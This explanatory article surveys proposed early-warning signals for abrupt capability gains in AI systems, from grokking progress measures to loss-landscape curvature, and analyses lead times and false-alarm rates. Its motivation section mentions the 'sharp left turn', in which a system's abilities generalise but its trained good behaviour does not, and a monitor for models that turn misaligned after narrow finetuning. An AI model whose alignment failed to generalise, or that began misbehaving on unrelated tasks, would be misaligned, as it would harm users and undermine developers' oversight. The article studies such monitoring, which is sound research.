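# Leading indicators of an imminent capability transition in AI systems

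## What a warning of a capability transition must achieve

A capability transition is an abrupt gain in what an AI system can do. It can appear during a single model's training, between small and large models, or between successive releases. Researchers have proposed several measurements that might change before such a gain, including quantities computed from a network's internals, the geometry of the loss landscape, and trends fitted to smaller or earlier models. A measurement is a leading indicator if it changes before the transition and someone could read it at that time.

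### Terms

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network predicts its training data. In a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. A training run is the whole sequence of these steps.

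A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in a training run. Checkpoints let researchers go back and measure things nobody thought to measure at the time, though this also causes problems, discussed later. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

A circuit is a group of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, formally defines a circuit as part of a graph of the model's computation, where the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information.

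### Three axes

Within one training run, the horizontal axis is the number of training steps. The best-studied example of a transition within a run is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, and suddenly, succeeds on new ones.

Transitions across model sizes are measured against the number of parameters or the compute. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) collects examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time in versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion, and 80% with 175 billion. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The last two GPT-3 sizes differ more than thirteenfold, so the figures cannot show how abruptly addition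 improved between them. Researchers also dispute how much of such jumps comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

A new release may differ from the last in size, data and training method all at once, so no single one of these variables can serve as the axis for comparing successive models. Only release date puts them in order, and it is often the only axis that people outside the developer can see.

A signal that appears partway through a training run can give at most the rest of that run as warning, whereas a trend across smaller models can in principle forecast the transition before anyone starts to train the large one.

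The loss alone gives little help with any of the three. Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task is a tiny slice of what a model can output, so performance on it can change fast while the average over everything stays smooth. They compare this to daily weather and seasonal averages. Barez and colleagues describe a more specific account, the quantisation model, in which a network learns many separate units of ability and may learn each one abruptly. Because the units occur in the data at different frequencies, the network learns them at different times, and the total loss falls gradually. If there were a thousand units of equal weight, learning one would account for only a thousandth of the total improvement, too little to notice on the loss curve.

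### Why alignment researchers want a warning

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and most of its tests apply to current models. Ganguli and colleagues argued that harmful abilities that no small model has may emerge in a large one, and that developers may find them hard to anticipate.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody should wait for a clear sign that AI of general human ability is near, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". He wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving the building socially acceptable, and that there will be no equivalent for AI.

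Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities at some point begin to generalise far beyond its training but the good behaviour instilled by that training does not. Soares also expected little further advance evidence. If that is right, reassuring tests from before the turn are weak evidence of how the system will behave after it, and it becomes useful to know when the turn will happen. The premise is contested, and a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities.

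### Leading, coincident and retrospective signals

Economists distinguish statistics that move before the economy turns from those that move with it. The same distinction matters for capability transitions, and it is easy to miss because a signal can track a transition very closely without giving any advance notice of it.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each acquired a particular copying ability. One alarm tracked a component that forms before the copying circuit. Another tracked the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight to give it the best possible chance. Both put the 30 runs in almost exactly the right order, each with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). But the first alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, which took between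 5,650 and 7,400 steps to appear. The loss alarm came a median of only 50 steps before, and in at least one run it came after the ability had appeared. Howe calls the loss rule a "nowcast". In the terms used here, it is close to a coincident signal, one that changes at the same time as the transition.

Only an alarm that comes before a transition gives time to prepare, but a monitor's headline score can count leading and coincident alarms together. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied a change in conduct rather than ability. Models given further training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, sometimes start to misbehave on unrelated questions. The paper's monitor reads the network's internal activity at each checkpoint. In 20 of 24 runs that turned dangerous, it raised its alarm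 at or before the point where misbehaviour crossed the danger threshold. That count does not separate early alarms from simultaneous ones, and because the checkpoints were ten steps apart, a shorter lead would not have been detected. A coincident alarm can still be useful, because reading activations takes less compute than generating and grading answers, and the alarm can signal when to run that fuller test.

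A retrospective signal is one that researchers can compute or interpret only once they know about the transition. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers analyse the trained network to work out how it performs the task, define a quantity that tracks that mechanism, and then compute the quantity for checkpoints saved during training. The resulting curve may rise long before the visible score does, but researchers could not have drawn it during the run because they did not yet know what to measure. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes preceding behavioural ones are retrospective.

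A signal found retrospectively in one run can still be tested as a warning, but the test requires new runs. Researchers can fix the signal's definition and threshold, start the new runs, and check whether the alarm comes before the transition. Howe did this, and publicly recorded the rule before the new runs existed.

### Five questions for every signal

These distinctions lead to five questions that any proposed warning has to answer:

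1. Did the signal change before the capability appeared?
2. How long before?
3. How often did it fire when no transition followed?
4. Could someone have read it without knowing the outcome?
5. Did it give a time of arrival, or only a yes or no?

Answering the first two requires a date for the transition, and the choice of date is less innocent than it looks. One natural rule puts the event at the point where a run reaches half of its own best score. Howe abandoned that rule after it failed twice, because one freak value late in training can move the threshold and with it the date. It has another defect: a run's best score is unknown until the run is over. Howe therefore dates an event by the first crossing of a fixed level of performance, and defines the lead time as

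lead time = time of the transition − time of the alarm.

Training steps are the natural unit within a run, but they are of little use to anyone who has to act, because a thousand steps may take minutes on a toy network and far longer on a large one.

A long lead time is also easy to achieve if false alarms are not penalized. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest lead possible, but it is worthless. Ecologists met this problem earlier when looking for statistical signs that a lake or a fishery is about to collapse. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) complained that proposed methods rarely came with error rates, and showed that a more sensitive threshold misses fewer collapses but raises more false alarms.

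Their companion paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), explains how a bad indicator can look good. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards collapse, and some died out by chance. For 266 of these, they computed the two standard warning statistics, the variance of the population and its correlation with its own recent past, over the period just before the collapse. Both statistics tended to rise, as if the population had been nearing a tipping point, because the run of bad luck that killed the population also raised them. Anyone who tested the indicators only on historical collapses would have wrongly concluded that the rise was caused by an approaching tipping point.

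The equivalent mistake in machine learning is to search only the checkpoints of a run already known for its transition. Some metric will have risen beforehand, whether or not it is a reliable warning. The remedy is to include negative runs, which are training runs in which the capability does not appear. Howe distinguishes several kinds. Some runs stopped too early and would have gained the capability with more training, so an alarm there is arguably correct. Others learned the wrong structure. Others are negative by design, for instance because the experimenter removed the data that the capability depends on. This last kind gives the cleanest count of false alarms, but it is missing at the frontier. As Howe notes, a leading developer has one run of its largest model and no matching run in which the capability was blocked.

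Forecasting whether a capability will appear is different from forecasting when. Howe places an earlier predictor of grokking, based on oscillations early in the loss curve, in the first category because it separates runs that will grok from those that will not, but does not predict when. That may be enough to decide whether to prepare at all. Scheduling the preparation requires a time interval in which the capability is expected to appear, and a record of how often such intervals have been right. If a forecaster attaches 90% confidence to them, about nine in ten should contain the event.

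### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer divides training into 100 monitoring periods, 2 of which immediately precede a transition. Even an alarm that catches 95% of such periods and fires falsely in only 5% of the rest would give, on average, 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false ones, so only about 28% of its alarms would be true.

In general, if *p* is the share of periods that precede a transition, *s* the share of those that the alarm catches, and *f* the rate at which it fires in the others, then

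share of alarms that are true = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and *f* matters far more than *s*:

| Periods before a transition, per 100 | Caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 1.9 | 4.9 | 28% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 2.0 | 4.9 | 29% |
| 2 | 95% | 1% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 66% |
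| 2 | 60% | 1% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

Perfect sensitivity raises the share of alarms that are correct by one percentage point. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% more than doubles that share, and the increase is nearly as large even for a detector that misses 40% of transitions.

An alarm that is right 28% of the time is still useful, because it raises the probability of a transition from 2% to 28%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the response to an alarm. Running an extra evaluation each time takes little effort. Halting a large training run each time is harder to sustain, because five of every seven halts would be unnecessary, and people who have sat through several false alarms tend to ignore later ones.

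Showing that a false-alarm rate is small also takes many runs. If an alarm stays silent through 30 negative runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10% (at the usual 95% confidence), and at that rate only 16% of the alarms in the example would be true. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 silent negative runs, which is feasible for toy networks. Yudkowsky remarked that a thousand Earths might supply the statistics to show whether a computer's victory at Go reliably precedes general AI. Small training runs are the closest substitute researchers have for such repeated trials, but they only provide evidence about the narrow abilities that small networks acquire.

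Finally, a false alarm rate is interpretable only if its unit is given, because the rate per checkpoint and the rate per run can differ by a factor of ten on the same data. Nghiem and colleagues report false alarms at 2.0% of safe checkpoints, with 13 checkpoints in each run. If the errors were independent, 23% of runs that stayed safe throughout would raise at least one false alarm. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints probably cluster, which would make the real share lower.

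## Modular addition: progress hidden behind a flat test score

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on arithmetic and other rule-based tasks, and showed each network only some of the possible problems. Accuracy on the rest stayed near chance for a long stretch of training, then jumped.

The usual statistics do not show whether a transition is coming during the plateau. Xu (2026) notes in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never generalise. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell these cases apart.

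### Sparse parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed hidden progress on sparse parity, a simpler task than arithmetic. Each input is a string of *n* numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of *k* of them. The network has to discover which *k*. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate subsets. A few dozen labelled examples are enough, in principle, to identify the right one, but the search is hard because a rule that uses two of the three correct inputs and one wrong one predicts the label no better than a coin toss.

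Loss and error stay flat for most of training, then drop abruptly. The network does not seem to be guessing subsets at random until it finds the right one, because random guessing would sometimes succeed early. Among a million random searches through 19,600 subsets, about 50 would find the answer on the first guess. Barak and colleagues ran a million training trials and saw no successes near the start. They also found that runs with the same starting weights but different training examples finished at similar times, which is hard to explain by luck.

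Their explanation uses the gradient, which gives the change in the loss as each weight changes. One example is a neuron that starts with equal weight on every input and outputs their sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For a relevant input, the gradient depends on how strongly the majority vote of all the inputs correlates with the product of the other *k* − 1 relevant ones. For an irrelevant input, it depends on the majority vote's correlation with a product of *k* + 1 inputs. The first correlation is stronger when *k* is small compared with *n*.

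The smallest useful example has five inputs, of which two matter. The correlations are then 3/8 for the relevant inputs and −1/8 for the irrelevant ones, so the first training step increases the relevant weights three times as much as it decreases the others. (When *k* is odd, both correlations are zero by symmetry, and the neuron needs a constant offset to make them differ.) The difference between the correlations shrinks as *n* grows, and each batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of it. Learning is therefore slow, but the network moves towards the answer from the first step.

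To make this movement visible, Barak and colleagues plotted the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value:

ρ(*t*) = max over *i* of |*wᵢ*(*t*) − *wᵢ*(0)|.

Noise also moves weights, but random movement grows with the square root of the number of steps, while steady drift grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the plots, ρ rose while loss and error stayed flat, and its curve was distinguishable from that of a network trained on pure noise. The loss moved only after the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

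Anyone could compute ρ during a run, because it does not depend on knowing which inputs matter. The relevant weights overtake the rest before the loss drops, but only an observer who already knows which inputs matter can see this happen. Barak and colleagues did not try to model how ρ grows, so they give no threshold for raising an alarm and no lead time. They also define a progress measure broadly, as any function of the state of training that carries information about the time remaining. They point out that the step count would qualify for a program that tries every subset in a fixed order.

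These networks saw fresh examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorize. When Barak and colleagues instead used a small fixed training set, they could produce grokking with a suitable amount of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

### How a transformer adds modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and take the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

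There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network was a one-layer transformer, with an attention stage that combines information from the two numbers, followed by 512 neurons. It gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Each epoch, or pass through the training pairs, was a single training step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

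Nobody programmed a method of addition into the network. The one it learned treats numbers as rotations:

1. The network turns *a* into the pair cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. This pair is a point on a circle, and increasing *a* by one moves the point by *k*/113 of a turn. The network does the same with *b*.
2. The attention stage and the neurons combine the two rotations into one, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). A surplus of 113 amounts to a whole number of turns and leaves the point where it was, so the remainder needs no separate calculation.
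3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output stage rotates back by *c*, which gives cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds up the results.

A single frequency may not clearly separate a wrong answer from the correct one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

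To check that the network worked this way, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of its output. Without the five key frequencies, it did no better than guessing. When they kept those five and deleted all the others, its loss fell by 70%, so the others had been slightly harmful.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Researchers can apply the same deletions to any checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs into waves of different frequencies, then computed two quantities.

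Restricted loss is computed using only the waves at the key frequencies, plus a constant. This isolates the rotation circuit, so the loss is low if that circuit can give the right answers by itself.

To compute excluded loss, the researchers removed those waves, kept everything else, and measured the loss on the training pairs. This isolates memorization, because a memorized table of answers should be spread thinly across many frequencies, so removing five of them barely harms it. Once the network relies on the rotation circuit even for pairs it has memorized, removing the same five does a lot of damage and excluded loss rises.

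Together, the curves split the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

Test accuracy jumped during cleanup, after the circuit for the general method had formed. By then the network contained both this circuit and a memorized solution. Both gave the right answer on training pairs, but the memorized one only added noise on unseen pairs. Weight decay removed the memorized solution because the circuit could fit the training pairs with smaller weights.

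The network could therefore generalise while its test score was still near chance, if someone deleted the other frequencies by hand. The low score did not prove that the ability was missing.

### The case as a warning

The excluded loss began to rise at about epoch 1,400, and the test loss began its sudden drop at about epoch 9,400. This lead of about 8,000 epochs is 85% of the training before the drop, but it is less impressive than it looks.

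Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the fully trained network. Frequencies from an earlier run can't be reused, because when they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting point, each settled on its own set of three or four. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In their original form, the measures can therefore be computed only after training is finished.

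A footnote in the paper describes a version of excluded loss that needs no finished network from the same run. It computes the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the highest value. Nanda and colleagues found that the resulting curves looked broadly similar. This version could serve as a live monitor for new runs on modular addition. But researchers know to look for frequencies only because they first analyzed a network that had already grokked, and they can't do that for an ability that no network has yet acquired.

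Predicting when the transition will happen is harder. In all five runs, memorization was complete by around epoch 1,400, but grokking came at different times. An alarm tied to the first rise in excluded loss would probably have gone off at about the same epoch in each run, however far away grokking was. The point where excluded loss levels off matches the transition much better, but it comes as test loss starts to drop, so it is a coincident signal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting when the transition will happen. Three years later, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still listed the length of the grokking delay among its open questions.

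The timing also depends on choices made before training. Grokking came later with less training data or weaker weight decay. Networks trained on 60% or more of all pairs generalised at once, with no plateau. A threshold tuned on one configuration might therefore fail on another.

There is very little evidence on false alarms. Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay that never grokked, and its excluded loss never rose, which is the right result. But one run without a false alarm is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 95% at the usual confidence level. Their networks trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs, and those that added modulo 53 with the standard weight decay also failed to generalise. They report only ordinary training and test results for these runs, so it remains unclear whether a rotation circuit started to form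 and then stalled, which is the most likely source of false alarms.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Barez and colleagues note that grokking experiments differ from language model training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the same examples, and that no study has shown the quantitative findings to carry over. A side experiment by Nanda and colleagues suggests that the abrupt gains might. They trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, with fresh examples at every step. The network did not memorize examples and showed no gap between training and test loss, so by definition it did not grok. The loss still fell in distinct steps as the network learned to produce one digit of the answer after another. Abrupt gains can therefore occur without a memorized solution for weight decay to remove, and in such cases an alarm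 based on excluded loss would have nothing to measure.

### Measures that do not require taking the network apart

Nanda and colleagues hoped to find progress measures that work on any task and could be developed on small networks, then applied to large ones. One candidate in their data was the sum of the squared weights, which can be computed without knowing the network's frequencies. It fell gradually during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, but it may only be a by-product of the change that causes generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tested this by controlling the size of the weights while tracking spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly activity is spread across directions inside the network. Entropy drove the delay in generalisation more directly than weight growth did.

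Experimenters who know the rule in advance can also do without the finished network. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapted restricted and excluded loss to a task in which the correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. Because the experimenters knew the pattern, they could separate the rule from the rest of the output at any checkpoint. This suits laboratory tasks, but nobody can write down the correct output pattern for an ability such as finding flaws in software. The comparison also couldn't reveal false alarms, because it used four runs chosen for having clearly grokked.

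Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, proposed a quantity that takes one line to compute. A network represents each input number *i* as a list of values, its embedding φ(*i*). Their measure, the main embedding difference (MED), is the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers:

MED = (1/*p*) × the sum over *i* of ‖φ(*i* + 1) − φ(*i*)‖,

where *p* is the modulus and the last number counts as a neighbour of the first. They tested it with moduli of 47, 97, 211 and 379. In all four cases, MED and the test loss changed almost in unison. Gu and colleagues present this as the measure's strength, since it tracks the test loss without test data. For a forecaster it is a weakness, because it makes MED a coincident signal. MED also presupposes that the inputs have a meaningful order, as numbers do and words do not.

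Some of their other experiments suggest how such a measure could mislead. In transformers with more layers, MED kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated sharply. They also showed that the choice of training pairs can limit a network's peak test accuracy. They arranged the 97 × 97 possible pairs in a grid and withheld part of it from training. Test accuracy still peaked at 99% when they withheld a square about 30 wide, but at only 57% when the square was about 60 wide. When they withheld a strip covering about 70% of the grid, accuracy never exceeded 8% and grokking disappeared. Gu and colleagues conclude that evenly spaced embeddings, which weight decay encourages, are not sufficient for grokking. If so, MED could improve in a run that never generalises.

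In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test so far. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns that representation into an answer. Their main measure, the critical dimension, applies to the encoder. They group the representations by correct answer and project them at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low value means the encoder has sorted the inputs well. Computing it requires the correct answers but no theory of how the network finds them.

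Chou and colleagues measured the critical dimension in transformers and simpler networks trained on modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations. In every combination of task and network, it began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. Averaged over three runs for each combination, 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples happened before that point, as did 5% to 50% of its total fall on test examples. So the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found with a tailor-made measure also appears with a generic one, and on more than one task.

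These percentages have two defects as warning signs, though. Each is a share of the total fall, which is unknown until the run is over, so an observer who sees the critical dimension drop cannot tell whether it has gone 5% of the way or half. The range is also very wide. At the lower end of the test figures, 95% of the change comes after the transition has begun, which leaves little to detect beforehand. The paper gives no threshold or lead times, and Chou and colleagues call their quantities diagnostic measures, not progress measures.

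Chou and colleagues also examined a case in which their generic measure, the critical dimension, moved in the wrong direction. An earlier study had reported grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after multiplying the network's initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Test accuracy did rise late, but the critical dimension increased during the plateau, which means the encoder was getting worse. Final accuracy was only about 80%, whereas a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. With standard training, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared. Chou and colleagues classify the example as spurious grokking caused by the unusual training setup. That is a reasonable explanation, but an observer waiting for the critical dimension to fall would have had no warning that test accuracy was about to rise.

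## Alarms for grokking that need no knowledge of the mechanism

Ecologists and climate scientists were looking for an all-purpose alarm long before machine learning researchers were. Marten Scheffer and colleagues made a well-known case for one in 2009, based on critical slowing down: as a system nears a tipping point, it takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. A minimal model is a quantity *x* that keeps a fraction *a* of its distance from equilibrium at each time step and also receives a random push:

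*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + random push.

A disturbance halves in one step at *a* = 0.5 but takes more than six steps to halve at *a* = 0.9, where new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. The correlation between successive values equals *a*. The variance is that of the pushes multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*²), a factor that rises from 1.3 to 5.3 between these two values of *a*. Boettiger and Hastings tested both statistics on their simulated populations. Anyone with a record of the system can compute them without a theory of what drives it.

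The sign did badly for epileptic seizures, where it had seemed promising. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes implanted at about 1,650 brain sites in 28 patients. They compared the hours before 105 seizures with the rest of the recordings, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times. Only about a seventh of the sites showed a larger difference than chance would produce, and at most of those the two statistics fell before a seizure instead of rising. After further checks, signs of slowing remained in two or three patients, at 1–2% of their sites. Much of the variation in both statistics followed the daily cycle.

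*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (2020) is more favourable to slowing as a warning sign in epilepsy. According to the paper, slowing can generally be expected when something drives the system towards the transition at a moderate pace and the system responds roughly linearly near equilibrium. Neither condition obviously holds for a neural network in training, so theory gives no strong reason to expect the classic statistics to work for grokking.

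An early attempt used something close to variance. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) removed the slow trend from the training loss and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations over the first 400 steps. They did this across a grid of learning rates (the size of each training step) and weight decays, and the pattern of oscillation energy across the grid resembled the pattern of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The method was meant to save compute by abandoning hopeless runs early, and it doesn't predict when grokking will happen. They also counted every run that generalised as grokking, with or without a delay, so part of what they predicted was ordinary successful training. Large learning rates increased the oscillations without producing grokking.

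### The commutator defect

The most ambitious of the newer alarms comes from Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. It probes the loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. The measurement has four steps:

1. Save the current weights and draw two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. Take one gradient step on A and then one on B. Call the end point *P*.
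3. Go back to the saved weights and take the steps in the opposite order, B and then A. Call this end point *Q*.
4. Divide the distance between *P* and *Q* by the lengths of the two first steps, *u* (on A) and *v* (on B):

*D* = ‖*P* − *Q*‖ / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖).

*D* is the commutator defect. If the slope of each batch's loss were the same everywhere, the order of the batches would not matter and *D* would be zero. Xu compares the curved case to walking on a sphere, where going east and then north leads to a different place from going north and then east.

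An example with a single weight shows what the division does. A's loss has its minimum at 0 and a slope equal to the weight, while B's has its minimum at 1 and a slope equal to the weight minus 1. If the weight starts at 3 and the step size is 0.1, a step on A followed by one on B gives 2.53, and the reverse order gives 2.52. The gap is 0.01, the first steps have lengths 0.3 and 0.2, and *D* is about 0.17. If the weight starts at 1.5, the gap is still 0.01, but the first steps shrink to 0.15 and 0.05, and *D* is about 1.33. *D* is eight times larger even though the curvature is the same everywhere. Xu treats the defect as a measure of curvature, but it can also rise because the gradients have become small, as they tend to do once a network has memorized its training examples.

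The alarm goes off when the defect, *D*, exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements in the run. The rule requires no test data or theory of the task, and a monitor could apply it during training. Each measurement of *D* takes four gradient computations, and Xu repeats it several times with fresh batches and uses the median.

In three runs on each of four modular arithmetic operations, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* extends the test to the SCAN benchmark and the Dyck task. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings gives the nesting depth at each position in a string of 24 parentheses.

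Xu trained 13 networks on SCAN, and 12 grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in all 11 runs that Xu analysed for lead time, but never went off in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 of 16 networks grokked, and the alarm went off before grokking in all 15. The tables of individual runs omit the two networks that did not grok, so they do not show whether the alarm went off in those.

### An alarm in the first tenth of a run

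Xu fitted a formula to the 11 SCAN runs:

lead = 0.149 × *t*^1.18,

where *t* is the step at which the network groks. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be perfect). But the exponent is greater than 1, so the lead grows faster than the run itself, and beyond about 39,000 steps the formula gives a lead longer than the whole run. Six of the 11 runs show how it compares with the data:

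| Learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) | Actual lead | Lead from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 800 | 1,700 | 900 | 970 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 1,030 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,650 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 | 13,600 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 27,000 | 25,000 | 25,200 |
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 | 139,600 |

For the slowest run, the formula puts the alarm almost 25,000 steps before training began.

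The third and fourth rows show a more serious problem. These two runs had the same learning rate and an alarm at the same step, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Across the 11 runs, the latest alarm came about four times as late as the earliest, while the latest grokking came 68 times as late as the earliest. Because the alarm time varies so much less, the lead time depends mostly on how long the run took to grok.

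This also accounts for the exponent, which Xu presents as evidence that the warning improves when training is slow. If an alarm went off at step 1,500 of every run, regardless of what was about to happen, its lead would be 12% of a 1,700-step run and 99% of a 115,000-step run. A curve fitted to these leads would also have an exponent above 1. An alarm in the first tenth of a run has a lead of at least nine tenths of the run, but it gives very little idea of whether the run will last 4,000 steps or 100,000.

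The formula doesn't help during a run either, because it takes the grokking time as its input. After an alarm, a forecaster would have to solve it for the grokking time. An alarm at step 1,500 gives two solutions, about 4,750 and 29,300 steps, and an alarm later than about step 2,400 gives none.

The alarm has the same problem on Dyck. At a learning rate of 0.001, it went off at step 200 in all three runs, while the first three measurements were still setting the baseline. The networks did not grok until steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

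Those dates depend heavily on the definition of grokking, which here requires a test accuracy of at least 98% at three consecutive evaluations. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu dates grokking to the first evaluation at 95% or more. By that rule, the same three Dyck runs grokked at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000, and the average lead falls from about 4,700 steps to 800. On SCAN, at a learning rate of 0.0001, it falls from about 5,800 steps to 2,000. Much of the reported warning time therefore comes after the network has reached 95% accuracy. The stricter rule has a purpose, though, because accuracy on Dyck at the highest learning rate crossed the 98% line more than 80 times in each run.

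### Runs that never grok

The controls suggest that this alarm, which gives little information about timing, also fails to separate the runs that will grok from those that will not. On modular arithmetic, Xu included two formulas, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*, that the network never learned to generalise. The defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold threshold. Xu also trained networks without weight decay on the four operations that do grok. The defect grew at a comparable rate, but all except one of the networks memorised their answers without generalising. The exception grokked very late, at step 41,700.

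Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The SCAN run that grokked without an alarm casts some doubt on the claim that it is necessary, at least at this threshold. The defect eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline in every grokking run and at most 47 times in the two formulas that never grokked. But a higher threshold would not reliably separate the two groups early in training, when their curves overlap, and Xu reports that they separate only in retrospect.

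*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also mentions six controls trained without weight decay on SCAN and Dyck, with "no false positives". That phrase means none of the six networks grokked. The paper does not report how often the alarm went off in them, which is needed to calculate a false-alarm rate.

Xu also tried to change the defect directly. On modular addition, repeatedly pushing the weights in the direction that raises the defect did not bring grokking forward at any of four strengths, and neither did equally large pushes in random directions. On Dyck, a similar push roughly halved the time to grokking. On SCAN, gentle noise sped up grokking, and one strong push prevented it within the training budget. The defect's causal role therefore seems to differ between tasks, which makes it risky to use one task's threshold on another.

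### Reading the network's representations and answers

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes an alarm based on how the network arranges its inputs internally. The name stands for the ratio of distances between and within classes, where a class is the set of inputs that share a correct answer. Each input has a representation in the network's second-to-last layer, and each class has a centre, the average of its representations. Then

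ILDR = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of inputs from their own centre.

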